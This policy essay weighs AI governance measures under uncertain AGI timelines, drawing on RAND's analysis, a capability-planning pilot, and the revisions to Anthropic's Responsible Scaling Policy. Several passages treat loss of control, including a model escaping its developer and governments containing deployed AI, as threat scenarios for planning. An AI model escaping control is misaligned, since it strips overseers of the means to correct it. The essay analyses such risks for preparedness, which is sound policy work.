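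After vetoing that bill, the governor asked a group of academics for advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended whistleblower protection, outside testing, incident reports and thresholds that officials can update. They thought officials should be able to change what a threshold measures, such as computing cost, as well as its value. They treated AGI as one uncertain possibility among several and drew on the history of the internet, consumer products and energy. The two groups reached similar lists from different starting points, which is modest evidence that the measures don't depend on an arrival date.

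Winter and Bullock claim that their measures would impose only "negligible burdens" on companies, though "small" is a fairer word for the whole package. Their best evidence is a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed, under which about five companies would each have emailed the government every few months. None of those companies objected to the basic idea. But reporting is a negligible burden only for a company that already runs the safety tests it would describe. Winter and Bullock also concede that audits would cost somewhat more, that publication can expose trade secrets, and that whistleblower laws may bring some frivolous lawsuits.

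The word "radical" refers to the budget. They think governments should be willing to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money", because even a 5 percent chance of improving the transition to transformative AI would repay the cost a thousand times over. That argument leaves out the size of the improvement. Suppose a good transition is worth £100 trillion more than a bad one, and a £1 billion programme has a 5 percent chance of helping at all. If helping means raising the chance of a good transition by one percentage point, the programme is worth £50 billion. If it means raising that chance by one in a million, the programme is worth £5 million and wastes almost all of its budget. An official can't tell from the size of the stakes which kind of programme is on offer.

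### Sorting policies by their dependence on dates

RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes the same objection in general terms, warning that the case for preparing early, taken to extremes, can justify almost any spending on precautions.

The argument for preparing early is that preparing too late would do more harm than preparing too soon. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards while regulators improvise. If it arrives in 2050, the country will only have acquired its experts and testing laboratories earlier than necessary. The argument against is that money spent on speculative dangers cannot go to present ones, and that hasty rules help large companies that can afford to comply. Restrictions on open models could also weaken defensive uses of AI, and nobody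 can measure how much research a rule has discouraged.

RAND separates policies by how much they depend on when AGI arrives. Technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems, tracking of trends and forums for international talks are useful whenever it comes. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if AGI is close, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if it is not.

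Different policies should also respond to different evidence. Security measures should depend on what a model can do, because a model that helps design a pathogen is dangerous even before anyone sells it. Help for workers can depend on actual job losses, but governments must set up retraining schemes and stronger unemployment insurance beforehand, because doing so takes years. RAND recommends continuing to support domestic AI research whatever the forecasts. This may make sense whenever advanced AI arrives but, like the White House's 2016 research policy, it isn't robust to the possibility that advanced AI is dangerous.

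Running costs also make it harder to tell which measures are useful whenever AGI arrives. Imagine a testing office that costs £20 million to set up and £10 million a year to run, and that will prevent £300 million of harm when AGI arrives. Without discounting, the office is worth its cost only if AGI arrives within 28 years. If it also prevents £10 million of harm a year from present systems, that benefit offsets the running costs and the arrival date hardly matters. Robust measures are therefore easiest to find among those that do some good before the technology arrives, and people who favour near-term policy have a reason to support these too.

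### Planning by capability

Another approach is to ask what a government would need to be able to do in an emergency, without first estimating how likely the emergency is. Mengesha and colleagues tried this in their August 2026 pilot covering loss of control over AI, concentration of power, and AI's biological and cyber dangers.

For each of these four classes, they chose three questions with two possible answers each, which gives eight combinations per class. For cyber scenarios, they asked whether someone intended the harm, whether few or many people had the capability, and whether the AI acted without human approval. The team looked for scenarios to fit the combinations, chose the most severe where several fitted, and arrived at 28 across the four classes. This method makes it harder for planners to fill the list with threats they already fear. In the United States, 12 of the 15 national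 planning scenarios from the mid-2000s involved terrorism, and they continued to shape the government's list of necessary capabilities long after the threats had changed.

The team defined a capability as an action applied to a target, such as containing a deployed AI system. For each scenario, raters first answered three yes-or-no questions:

- Does the capability meet a need in this scenario?
- Could a competent government use it in time without special preparation?
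- Would the response fail without it?

They then scored the capability from 1 to 3 for effectiveness and from 1 to 3 for side effects, where 3 is the most harmful. A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings:

| Decision rule | When a capability counts in a scenario |
|---|---|
| No-regret | It meets a need, with effectiveness of at least 2 and side effects of 2 or less |
| Decisive only | Effectiveness of 3, with side effects of 2 or less |
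| Do no harm | Effectiveness of at least 2, with side effects of 1 |
| Load-bearing | Nothing can replace it, and its effectiveness is at least 2 |
| Worst case | The same as load-bearing, but only in scenarios that threaten humanity's existence |

Cutting off a model's computing power might score 3 for both effectiveness and side effects if it would end a crisis but also shut down hospitals. It would fail the no-regret rule, but it would pass the load-bearing rule if nothing else could work.

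Each capability's priority under a rule is the share of scenarios in which it passes. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every rule. The exception was the decisive-only rule, under which containing deployed AI passed most often, in 32 percent of scenarios, and mobilising institutions passed in just 4 percent. The biological scenarios needed few capabilities, but some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once, with no substitutes, so a government that had most of them might still fail.

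The team treats the ranking as tentative because only 13 of its 65 capabilities have been rated, and any of the other 52 could matter more than the current leaders. Mobilising institutions may also rank high largely because it is so broad that it would help in almost any emergency. The method still involves some prediction. The team gave every scenario equal weight, but it acknowledges that choosing which scenarios to include is itself a form of weighting.

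They recommend naming in advance which institution would lead in each kind of crisis, and checking the government's contacts with AI companies and allied regulators. Both steps are inexpensive, and neither depends much on the ranking. In the 2007–08 financial crisis and COVID-19, governments built such contacts only after the crisis had started.

### What can wait for better AI

Some problems may become easier if governments leave them until AI can help. Searching for new drugs by hand today, for example, will achieve little if AI soon does it much faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse would leave a problem for later unless one of three things is true:

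- it will arrive before AI can help to solve it
- the opportunity to deal with it will close before then
- work today would make AI's help come sooner, improve it, or give more people access to it

Their point about closing opportunities is partly about lead times. If capable help arrives in year H, the remaining work takes R years even with that help, and the problem arrives in year C, leaving it for later works only if

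H + R ≤ C.

Suppose AI can draft an excellent treaty on mining asteroids by 2032, but governments then need five years to negotiate and ratify it. If companies start claiming asteroids in 2035, the treaty will be two years late.

Early decisions can also set precedents. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, and the last important one had survived almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Other deals are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the power and wealth from superintelligence to a 20 percent chance of all of it. Once one of them has superintelligence, it no longer has this reason to share. The 1970 declaration on the seabed gives this argument some support, because countries adopted it before they knew who would gain most. But a promise to share superintelligence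 is of little use unless someone can enforce it, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making it credible would be very difficult.

Their advice to prepare government for using AI is easier to act on. In 2025, American and British civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the best models available to the public. Changing procurement and security rules would help officials with their current work and might save months in a crisis.

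The rule depends on advanced AI being trustworthy. If it isn't, a government will have to deal with all its postponed problems at once, without the help it expected. Some of the suggested measures are also not safe for every arrival date. One is to start very rapid AI progress earlier so that the fastest period is less extreme, which could be a serious mistake if the early progress is itself dangerous.

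### If-then commitments

A government that postpones a measure needs a way to know when to start it. One option is a trigger, an observable event, fixed in advance, that is meant to set off a stated response. In AI policy the usual form is the if-then commitment, in which a developer promises to adopt a specific safeguard if a model shows a specific dangerous ability. Making this commitment doesn't require forecasting when the ability will appear.

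RAND recommends fixed triggers for reviewing plans, such as when AI does more than half of AI research, but warns against tripwires that start a response automatically. AI systems have passed professional examinations, reached top scores on tests designed to stay hard for years, and spread rapidly among consumers, yet policy didn't change dramatically after any of these milestones.

This is weaker evidence against triggers than it seems, because nobody had planned a response to those milestones. The same was true of the White House's 2016 milestones. The deep-sea mining rules, by contrast, did include a response. Nauru's notice started a two-year deadline for finishing the mining code, which governments missed.

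The most informative test so far is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In September 2023 the company published a list of model ability levels matched to safeguards. It committed to pausing development and deployment if a model was about to reach a level whose safeguards weren't ready. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks.

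One of Anthropic's triggers worked in May 2025, when the company switched on stricter safeguards aimed mainly at people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) reports that it could do this alone and at reasonable cost. The company also added the safeguards when it wasn't sure that a model had crossed a threshold.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause, before it reached the levels that would require the most difficult safeguards. It explained that the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Governments had also moved slowly, and RAND's strongest security standard,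 designed to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible" to meet.

The Dutch town faces a similar difficulty, but its council can measure the sea level with a gauge and knows the level at which the dyke will fail. Anthropic was unsure how capable its models were and what level of capability would be dangerous, and the models improved faster than it could study them.

Williams and Freund also point out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could mean expensive safeguards or a pause. The promise was never as firm as many people thought. A footnote allowed the company to relax its safeguards in an extreme emergency, and a later version extended this to cases where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without similar protection. Williams and Freund disliked the change of policy at first, but concluded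 that honesty was better than a promise Anthropic probably wouldn't keep. If they are right, the trigger would probably have failed when it mattered most.

The February revision also changed the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Before the revision, the next threshold was a model that could fully replace an entry-level researcher working remotely, and Anthropic would have had to make a case that it had reduced the resulting risks to an acceptable level. The new threshold was a model that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Once a model reached it, Anthropic had to pursue relevant goals from its own published safety plan, but these were "not hard commitments", so the company could miss them without breaking the policy. Anthropic had issued three more versions of the policy by the end of May.

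A company could declare that it had met a threshold for AI-accelerated research based on the progress it expected, before any current model had reached it. That would be good practice for the same reason that the town should start its barrier before the water reaches the top of the dyke. But it is easier to declare a threshold met when doing so doesn't require anyone to stop. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's October 2026 securities filing to mean that the company will slow down only if the whole industry does.

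Anthropic kept to its triggers when the response was affordable and it could act alone. A company can rewrite a trigger it sets for itself, so a trigger for a costlier response probably needs an outside judge and the force of law. Mengesha and colleagues note that developers' published thresholds differ substantially and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm when a model has crossed one.

### Powers that fade and powers that officials abuse

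A legal trigger would need a capable agency to act on it, and agencies don't stay capable by themselves. If a fifth of an office's trained staff leave each year and nobody replaces them, an office of 100 has 33 left after five years and 11 after ten. Political decisions can take effect faster than attrition. For example, the Biden administration's reporting rule disappeared after President Trump revoked the executive order it was based on. A reader of Bullock's article argued that a June 2026 Supreme Court ruling, which ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission, would make it very difficult to build an expert staff there.

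Governments can also misuse what they build. Bullock says he can't promise that officials won't abuse the new powers. He and Winter rely on oversight by elected politicians and suggest barring governments from using AI systems that would carry out illegal orders. They deliberately left wider emergency powers off their list. In their view, the American government was already misusing powers meant for use against foreign adversaries and in wartime to punish Anthropic for its lawful position in a contract negotiation.

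Winter and Bullock's list leaves a gap. Containing deployed AI was the capability most often decisive in Mengesha and colleagues' pilot, and a government might need emergency powers to do it. A government that followed the list exactly could learn of a dangerous system in time but have no legal way to shut it down. The pilot is too small to show that emergency powers are worth the risk of abuse, but "robust" measures may omit the ones that matter most in a crisis.

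### If AI arrives within a few years

These measures are also less likely to be useful if AGI arrives early. In early 2026 some leaders of AI companies expected it within one to four years. RAND concedes that if they are right, many of its recommended preparations may not be ready in time, and events may make most of its research programme irrelevant.

Lead times within the package vary widely. Congress could pass a whistleblower law in months, and companies that already test their models could start reporting the results soon afterwards. Recruiting a large testing staff, agreeing on security standards and negotiating treaties would take years. RAND advises beginning at once and giving priority to whatever governments can do quickly. For example, a prime minister could decide this week which agency would take charge if a model escaped its developer's control.
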